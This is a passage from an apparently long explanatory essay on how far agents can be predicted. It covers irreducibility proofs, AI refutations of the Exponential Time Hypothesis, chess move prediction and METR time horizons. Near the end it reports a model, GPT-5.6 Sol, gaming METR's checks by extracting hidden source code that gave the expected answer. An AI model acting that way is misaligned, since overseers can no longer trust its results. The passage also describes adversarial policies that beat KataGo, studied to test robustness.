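David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that Scriven's argument assumes that both the predictor and the contrarian have enough time to calculate what the other will do. Either one could do this given enough time, but each would need more time than the other, so they cannot both succeed. The argument therefore doesn't show that any contrarian is unpredictable to everyone.

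Even a very simple device can falsify a prediction if the predictor announces it. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, marked "It will be on" and "It will be off", and is wired to do the opposite of whichever button you press. You can't correctly announce the lamp's state by pressing a button, even if you know everything about the wiring. Pressing the button is one of the causes of the lamp's state, so you need a forecast that is still true after you announce it, and for this lamp there is none. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*, because it seems that someone who knew all the facts and laws of a deterministic world should be able to state in advance what will happen.

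A prediction kept from the lamp has no such effect. Someone in the next room who hears which button you press can predict the lamp's state correctly every time. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) makes the same distinction in a theory of free will. On this theory, an act is not fully free if a forecast of it was already available to the agent or to anyone exchanging information with the agent. A forecast "wholly isolated" from them doesn't make the act less free.

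It may be difficult to keep a prediction secret from a very intelligent agent, which could run its own copy of the predictor or guess what its observers expect. But knowing the prediction matters only if the agent has a reason to act on it. A player of matching pennies does, because the opponent profits from a correct guess. A friend driving you to the airport has no reason to make you late after hearing you say that you will be on time.

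A published forecast can be accurate even when it changes people's behaviour. Herbert Simon showed this for election forecasts in 1954, provided voters' reactions change smoothly with the published figure. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, and loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 52% would be wrong because it would reduce the candidate's share to 51%, but a forecast of about 51.3% would be right. The lamp has no such solution, because it can only be on or off.

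Similar arguments apply to what an agent can know about itself. According to Clech, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied them to decision makers to explain why people feel they have free will. If you can't in general find out what you will decide any faster than by deciding, your choice will seem open until you have made it. David Wolpert proved that devices inside a universe cannot infer everything about it, whatever its laws of physics are.

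### A definition of irreducibility

Zwirn, a physicist, and Delahaye, a computer scientist, set out to replace Wolfram's informal definition of irreducibility with an exact one. They write f(n) for the state of a process after n steps and consider several definitions before choosing their own.

| Possible definition of an irreducible process | Why Zwirn and Delahaye reject it |
|---|---|
| Every way to find f(n) goes through exactly the same earlier states | A program could compute each state in a slightly altered form and correct only the last one, which is not a shortcut |
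| The shortest description of f(n) keeps getting longer, at least as fast as that of n | This also holds for a row that gains one black cell at each end at every step, which is trivial to predict |
| Producing f(n) takes a long time even from its shortest description | If f(n) is only a yes or a no, it has a short description that takes no time, however hard it is to find out which answer is right |
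| No program finds f(n) faster than running the process | A program might take just as long without going through the earlier states |

Zwirn and Delahaye base their own definition on an *enumerating machine*, which takes a number n and writes out f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). It is efficient if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor. An *approximation* to an enumerating machine writes other data, such as a row of cells with the colours swapped, from which a fixed second program can recover each f(i) in far less time than the efficient machine spends on an average value. Zwirn and Delahaye call f irreducible if every machine that correctly computes f(n) for all n is such an approximation. Any method of computing f(n) must then first produce f(1) to f(n−1), or something very close to them.

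They prove that no machine can then compute f(n) substantially faster than the efficient enumerating machine. If a machine computes an irreducible f, we can pause it each time it writes a piece of intermediate data and use the second program to write out the corresponding f(i). This adds a negligible amount of time, and the result is an enumerating machine, which cannot be faster than the efficient one.

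Powers of three are not irreducible, because you can compute one without computing all the smaller ones. You can reach 3¹⁰⁰ with eight multiplications instead of ninety-nine, by going from 3 to 9, 3³, 3⁶, 3¹², 3²⁴, 3²⁵ and 3⁵⁰. Zwirn (2013) uses powers of three as an example of a reducible process in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*. Yet in 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye had listed powers of two, written in decimal, among six candidates for irreducibility, and the same method works for them. Another candidate was the nth prime number, but mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a limit without listing them. The other four were factorials, a chaotic equation called the logistic map, and Rules 30 and 110. The 2011 paper leaves finding a proof for any explicit example as an open problem.

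Zwirn later distinguished *strongly* irreducible functions, for which finding the value at any n requires the earlier values, from irreducible ones, for which this is true of infinitely many n but not necessarily all. For example, if f is strongly irreducible, a function that equals f at odd n and 1 at even n is trivial to compute at even n but as hard to compute as f at odd n.

Zwirn also assumes that every function in question has a fastest program, ignoring constant factors. Manuel Blum's *speedup theorem* of 1967 shows that some functions have none. For any program that computes one of these functions, another program is exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. If the first takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a large input, the second might take only a thousand. The second program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. For such a function, it is meaningless to ask whether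 running the process is as fast as the fastest method.

Zwirn answers that Blum constructed these functions for the purpose, and that hardly anyone expects a natural problem to behave like this. Writing out all n rows of a cellular automaton whose pattern keeps widening takes at least about n² steps, because the rows contain about n² cells, and a simple program does it in about that many. But the assumption also covers programs that skip rows. Nobody has found the fastest program for row n of Rule 30, or proved that one exists.

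Even if somebody proved that an agent's complete state is irreducible, its outcomes could still be easy to predict, because an outcome is a different function of time from the complete state. In Rule 146, for example, it is easy to predict what happens to the black stretches.

### The claim that autonomy implies undecidability

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) goes further than these theorems and presents a proof that any truly autonomous system must have undecidable future behaviour. Azadi counts an agent as autonomous if it has internal states that depend on more than its present input, its own internal rules help generate its actions, and it can both read from and write to its environment.

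A vending machine meets all three conditions. It stores the amount of money it has received, its own rules determine whether pressing a button releases a chocolate bar, and it takes in coins and gives out snacks. But it has few states, so an engineer can list how it will respond to any input in each one.

Azadi first argues that an autonomous agent that can achieve arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation. This is nearly true by definition, since finishing a given computation is one possible goal. Azadi then tries to show how the agent would do it, by matching each state of a universal machine with a state of the agent, replacing the agent's decision rule with the machine's, and using the environment as the tape. But the definition of autonomy doesn't guarantee that the agent has enough states, or that its decision rule can be replaced by any other. At most, the proof shows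 what someone could build by rewiring an agent with enough states. The environment must also provide unlimited storage, and Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unbounded resources while real systems have strict limits.

The undecidability result then follows from the halting problem. Azadi encodes an arbitrary program in the starting state of the agent and its environment, so a method that could always determine whether the agent will ever reach a certain state could also determine whether any program halts. Like Turing's theorem, the result shows that no single method works for all starting states over unlimited time. It has little to do with autonomy, because the same questions are undecidable for software that runs other people's programs and has no goals of its own.

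A further theorem is supposed to show that undecidability implies irreducibility. It concerns the set of starting states from which a question about the agent's future is undecidable. This set is empty, because the answer for any single starting state is either yes or no, so a program that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" gives the right answer. The proof then assumes a fast way to compute the agent's state at any time t. Checking t = 1, t = 2 and so on would eventually reveal if the agent ever reached a given state. To get a contradiction, Azadi also needs a way to confirm that the agent will *never* reach that state. The proof introduces this with the words "If we could also construct", but fast prediction doesn't provide it.

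A system can be undecidable and still have an enormous shortcut. For example, a universal machine can be slowed down so that it idles for 2ᵏ steps after the kth step of its computation. After a million steps, it has done only about twenty steps of the computation, so anyone can find its state by doing those twenty. But whether it ever stops is still undecidable.

Azadi also holds that no artificial system, however complex, can have genuine agency or autonomy. If so, the theorem doesn't apply to AI. A weaker claim does hold for AI systems that can write and run their own programs with as much storage as they need. Such systems can carry out any computation, and no single method can answer every question about what they will ever do. But this follows directly from Turing's proof.

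Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a related claim about what agents can know of their own ability to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error ε in the initial measurements grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ measures how chaotic the system is. The forecast therefore stays within a tolerance δ until about

T = (1/λ) × log [ δ / (Cε) ]

where C is a constant. If errors double every two days, measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 6.6 days, however accurate the measurements already were. Ganguly argues that no agent can compute its own limit T for every such system, because doing so "relates to the halting problem". A proof would have to turn any given program into a chaotic system whose limit reveals whether the program stops, and Ganguly's sketch doesn't do this. For a single system with known λ and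 C, the formula lets an agent estimate its limit.

### When a problem only seems to have no shortcut

Theorists often believe that a problem is hard without having a proof. Bill Gasarch's blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) publishes two-year-old notes on such beliefs. One problem in the notes, 3SUM, is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Most researchers thought that no method could do this much faster than n² steps for a list of n numbers. The first reason Gasarch gives is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, though he adds that this is "not mathematical evidence". Similarly, the main reason to think that Rule 30 has no shortcut is that people have looked for one and failed.

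The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is a widely used belief of this type. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made of many short conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition lists a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its listed value. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Researchers have since proved hundreds of other results by assuming the hypothesis is true.

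The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a refutation by one of the company's models. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, leaving aside constants in the exponent and some smaller factors. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, which the hypothesis ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

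AI systems therefore found a shortcut that people had failed to find for 27 years, but it is a shortcut only for enormous puzzles. If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, the fraction log log n / √log n equals 1 when n is 65,536, and is still one half when n has 78 digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the running time above tries every setting unless the variables and clauses (the short conditions) number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, far more than any computer could store.

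Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs use. That method often solves puzzles from chip design with huge numbers of variables, although it can be extremely slow on others. So a problem can be very hard in its worst cases but manageable in the cases people need to solve. A shortcut that helps only beyond 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ is also no use to someone who has to predict an agent by next week.

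The refutation doesn't make every problem easier. Fortnow points out that results that assumed the hypothesis may still be true, though they have lost their support. The new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose using the older and weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis instead, and show how to derive lower bounds from it in much the same way. That hypothesis rules out only methods that take about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε greater than zero. The new algorithm is slower than that, so it doesn't refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which nobody has proved.

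Such a statement is hard to prove because it covers every possible method. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article claiming to prove that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

Proofs that no better method exists sometimes arrive unexpectedly. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch thought that either someone would soon improve on this or years would pass without an improvement, which would suggest that none was possible. In November, as he describes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved that any method that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications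 or divisions. The proof doesn't cover methods that work on the numbers' binary digits, and for those the question remains open. A proof that Rule 30 has no shortcut would have to cover every kind of method.

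## Chess and Go: predicted moves against predicted results

Computers have been stronger than every human chess player for about twenty years, so we can use chess to check the claims about actions and outcomes against records instead of theorems. People have played billions of games online, and we can use the records to measure how often a forecaster correctly predicts the next move and how often the stronger player wins.

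### Forecasting a result from two numbers

Chess organisations measure a player's strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it rises more if the beaten opponent was stronger. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, put weak players at about 500 and the strongest humans at about 3000. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

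expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Each 400-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 and 100 to 1 at 800.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A grandmaster rated 2600 should therefore score 99 of every 100 points against a club player rated 1800. This forecast uses only the two ratings, so someone who doesn't know how to play chess can make it.

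Moves are much harder to forecast than results. Suppose a forecaster predicts each move correctly 40% of the time and the game lasts 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.4⁴⁰, or about one in 10¹⁶. In a longer contest, the result becomes easier to forecast while the moves become harder. Leaving draws aside, a player with an expected score of 0.91 wins more than half of a ten-game match about 999 times in 1,000, but the chance of predicting all 400 moves is about one in 10¹⁵⁹.

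An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be much higher than the chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues played 2,000 games between two versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. The better version won 846, lost 223 and drew 931. Its score was 0.66, which the formula converts to a rating gap of 112 points, but it won only 42% of the games. Among very strong players, it is safer to predict that the better one won't lose than that it will win.

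### How often a program can name a person's move

The 40% figure is close to the accuracy researchers found when they used chess engines to predict human moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) sorted games from the website Lichess into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. Stockfish, limited to various search depths, chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time. The best version of Leela, another engine, reached 46%.

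Maia is a program trained on 12 million human games for each rating band to predict the move a person of that strength would play, whether good or bad. Its accuracy ranged from 46% to almost 53%, and each version did best on players close in strength to those it had learned from. Letting Maia look ahead at possible replies, which makes an engine play better, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Stockfish plays far better chess than the people in the test but predicts their moves less accurately than Maia does. Being better than people at an activity therefore doesn't guarantee being better at predicting them, at least for a program that does only that activity.

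Later programs have improved on this slowly. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single model for all skill levels. Monroe and colleagues tested several programs on 884,049 positions from fast games and found that the original Maia named 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0% and their own Maia-3 57.1%. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves. *Otter* (2026), which also uses the earlier moves and the players' clocks, named 55.2% on a different set of games, compared with 47.6% for a version that saw only the position. At 57.1% per move, a forecaster would name every move of a 40-move game only about once in five billion tries.

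Nobody expects these figures to approach 100%, because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, an amateur who meets the same position twice won't always play the same move. According to *Matilda*, training Maia on one person's own games adds 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. No predictor, however intelligent, could eliminate all of the remaining error using only the game records.

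### Do stronger players become easier to predict?

Strong players might be easier to predict because they agree on the best move, or harder because the predictor can't understand their reasons. There is evidence for both.

Stockfish chooses the same move as human players more often as their rating rises. Searching 15 half-moves ahead, it matched the moves of players rated 1100 about 36% of the time and those of players rated 1900 about 41%. All the programs also predicted human moves better when one move was clearly best, since most players can find obvious moves such as recapturing a piece.

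Monroe and colleagues divide a predictor's errors into those that come from randomness in the player and those that a better predictor could avoid. Weak players choose moves for simple reasons but inconsistently, so most errors in predicting them come from randomness. Accuracy on their moves levels off at around 50%, and larger models hardly help. Strong players are more consistent but more sophisticated, so a better predictor could avoid most of the errors. Enlarging the model improves accuracy on their moves several times as much as on weak players' moves. Monroe and colleagues don't know whether the best possible accuracy keeps rising with the player's strength, and their own models' accuracy falls for ratings above 2600.

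McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often two engines choose the same move. Leela's versions are rated on a separate scale, and the table compares weaker versions with the strongest, rated 3200.

| Version of Leela | Chooses the same move as the strongest version |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 28% |
| 1600 | 36% |
| 2200 | 48% |
| 2700 | 62% |

If a weaker version of Leela predicted the strongest version's moves by choosing its own, it would be right as often as their moves match. The match rates support the claim that prediction gets harder as the gap in ability grows. But the Maia model trained on games by players rated 1900 matched the strongest Leela 63% of the time, slightly more often than the 2700 version did, so strength isn't the only factor. Maia and Leela have similar neural networks, which may explain part of the agreement.

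Strong engines also haven't converged on the same moves. Stockfish at its deepest setting and the strongest Leela agreed only 47% of the time. Many positions have several equally good moves, so two engines can choose different moves without either being wrong.

Monroe and colleagues trained small networks to predict both the next move and the eventual result (win, draw or loss) from a position. One learned from human games and another from games Leela played against itself.

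| Games | Next move correct | Result correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 55.4% | 62.8% |
| Leela against itself | 58.5% | 89.0% |

Leela's moves were only slightly more predictable than people's, but the results of its games were much more predictable. A gap in skill can't explain this, because the same program played both sides. The most likely explanation is that Leela rarely loses an advantage, whereas people often do. If so, greater capability makes results more predictable even when the players are equally strong, provided the forecaster can see the position.

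### Teaching grandmasters to expect AlphaZero's moves

If strong players are hard to predict mainly because the predictor lacks knowledge, studying should make them easier to predict. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, with the best students they could find. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it may have ideas that no person has had.

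Schut and colleagues searched the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They called these patterns concepts. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose the final version's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped about a quarter of the rest because those fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's.

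Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles took part. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and afterwards attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
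|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White's queen sacrifice to work a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

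The sample is tiny, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves, and that the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Learning to look for stranger moves would still help someone predict AlphaZero. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the study, reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

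Even after studying, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the moves, although the researchers had deliberately picked difficult positions. The method also required access to AlphaZero's internals and search, which an outside observer may not have.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

A grandmaster who fails to predict AlphaZero's chess moves would still bet on it to win. A similar bet on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, would have lost against a program that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

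| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often one move before.

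The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats those amateurs but loses to the adversary. The Elo formula can't represent this cycle because it gives each player a single number. If KataGo were rated 2,000 points above the adversary, the formula would predict that the adversary scores one point in every 100,000 games. KataGo had built its record against particular kinds of opponent, like Wolfram's ten-state machine, which beat every two-state opponent but lost to some with three states.

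Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat any opponent almost every time.

Pelrine could not have predicted most of KataGo's moves, but he could predict its mistake in one kind of position, and that was enough for him to win when KataGo was expected to. An agent can therefore be far stronger than a person overall and still have a weakness the person can foresee. A forecast based on the agent's average strength can fail badly against an opponent who has looked for such a weakness.

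### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions per move.

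*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training a new adversary against each. The table shows the results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training from attack positions (KataGo's network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training the attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
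| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. An adversary trained from an early starting point against the nine-round defender won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, but one induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move.

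Tseng and colleagues found that defending against one known attack takes little compute, and suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. They tested KataGo networks only up to May 2024, so their results don't show how a newly trained adversary would do against today's. For the systems they did test, an observer could have predicted that a new attacker would find a way to win, even without knowing what that way would be.

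### Starting without a piece

The stronger player can also lose because of the starting position. In an odds game, the stronger side begins without one of its pieces. The *‘AI chess’ directory* lists a 2020 news report that the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when Komodo started without a knight. Anyone forecasting the match from ratings alone would have picked the wrong winner.

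Since then engines have overcome much larger handicaps. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that Leela without a rook would play like a human rated 2300 to 2500, which is below most grandmasters. By December 2025, Leela was beating grandmasters by wide margins at those odds in games of moderate speed, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost a match to Leela at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela also gave up its queen for a knight and still scored over 86% in 300 very fast games against strong players, in a challenge reported in March 2026 (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

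Elo's formula also works for odds games, once enough of them have been played. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler counted one month of games in which Leela began without a knight, and found that it scored 1,034.5 points from 1,123 games, or 92%, against opponents with an average rating of 2389. A score of 92% corresponds to a gap of about 430 points, so Leela without a knight performed like a player rated about 2820. Nobody could have calculated this rating from Leela's ordinary rating and the value of a knight.

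Sadler explains that finding the best moves matters much less in these games than keeping the position tense, and that Leela often gives up more pawns to do so. A developer writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the team tests new versions mainly against networks similar to Maia, which are trained on human games. The bots win because people make mistakes under pressure. Slower games help the human side, and the Jerusalem report found that a handicap widens the difference between fast and slow play. Forecasting an odds game therefore requires knowing which side is stronger, how the opponent errs and how much time they have.

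### What the rules of a game settle in advance

An observer of chess or Go knows both players' goals from the rules. KataGo's goal was clear even while it was losing. These games therefore can't show how well we could predict the results of an agent whose goal we had to infer from its behaviour.

The rules of chess and Go also list every possible result, so when AlphaZero sacrifices its queen, the loss matters only if it affects the game. Outside games, an agent can reach its goal and cause damage that nobody thought to include in the forecast. The rules define every legal move too, so Deep Blue could surprise its opponents only with moves they already knew were legal.

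Ratings come from many games played under the same rules, so the forecast that a player rated 800 points higher will average 0.99 points per game is reliable. A new AI system attempting a task for the first time has no comparable record, and its first failure may do too much harm for anyone to risk a second.

Researchers disagree about how far the KataGo results apply elsewhere. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The copy they attacked also could not learn between games, and a system that learned from each defeat might stop falling for the same trick. Tseng and colleagues see Go as a favourable case for defence, because the program is far stronger than people, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and the game is a contest, so learning to withstand attacks need not make a program worse at ordinary play. They expect AI systems to be harder to make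 reliable in more open-ended settings.

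## Experiments on predicting language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no rulebook that states their goal or lists their possible actions. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge amount of text, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody knows in advance everything the trained model will be able to do. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast both the behaviour of existing models and the abilities of future ones.

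### Abilities before training

A language model's *loss* is easy to forecast. Loss is the model's average Shannon surprise at the next fragment of text, so a model with a low loss gave high probabilities to the fragments that came next. It falls smoothly as developers enlarge the network, roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and α is a constant. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve, and predict the loss of a much larger one before training it.

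The developer can't tell from the loss which tasks the larger model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) called this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities paradoxical. It argued that the predictable loss encourages companies to build bigger models, while the unpredictable abilities make the consequences of releasing them hard to foresee. Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these *emergent abilities*, which they defined as abilities that can't be forecast by extrapolating the scores of small models.

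Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that much of the apparent suddenness with which larger language models gain new abilities came from the scoring. Suppose an addition problem has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If errors in the digits are independent, a steady improvement in accuracy on single digits looks like a jump in the test score.

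| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who tracks accuracy on single digits can predict the jump. This works for sums because we know which smaller skills the answer requires. For a task such as finding a security flaw in a program, nobody has a complete list of the skills or a formula for combining them.

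### Predicting success from the length of a task

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, found a way to forecast success on whole tasks without such a list. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

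Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure as it stood in the first half of 2026. METR had 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that checks the result. About four engineers typically attempted each task against the clock, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR then fits a curve to the results:

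log [ p / (1 − p) ] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are constants fitted for that model. The 50% horizon is the t at which log₂ t equals α/β.

The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with the task in place of the opponent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that in METR's original data, models could do a task 80% of the time about two doublings of the horizon after they could do it half the time. A model's 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of its 50% horizon, and doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. On that curve, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

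The percentages describe groups of tasks better than single tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who had watched it try a task once could therefore predict its second attempt much better than they could from the curve.

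### How the forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They extrapolated that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

Forecasters who used the trend have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for its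 predecessor, and Cotra (2026) raised her forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new horizon for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about a human work week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, this is at the top of Cotra's January range and well under the March guess.

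The forecasters agreed that horizons would keep growing but were wrong about how fast. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or 21 months at the old rate and 11 at the new one. The models themselves may also change the rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. An extrapolation that assumes a constant rate can't account for this effect.

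The time horizons are also much less certain than their rate of growth. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours and the model completed 14 of them at least once. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but plausible systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

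Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

A larger problem is that a checking program decides what counts as success when a horizon is measured. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such cases. An observer could have been fairly confident that Sol would pass the check and still have been wrong about whether it would do the task as intended.

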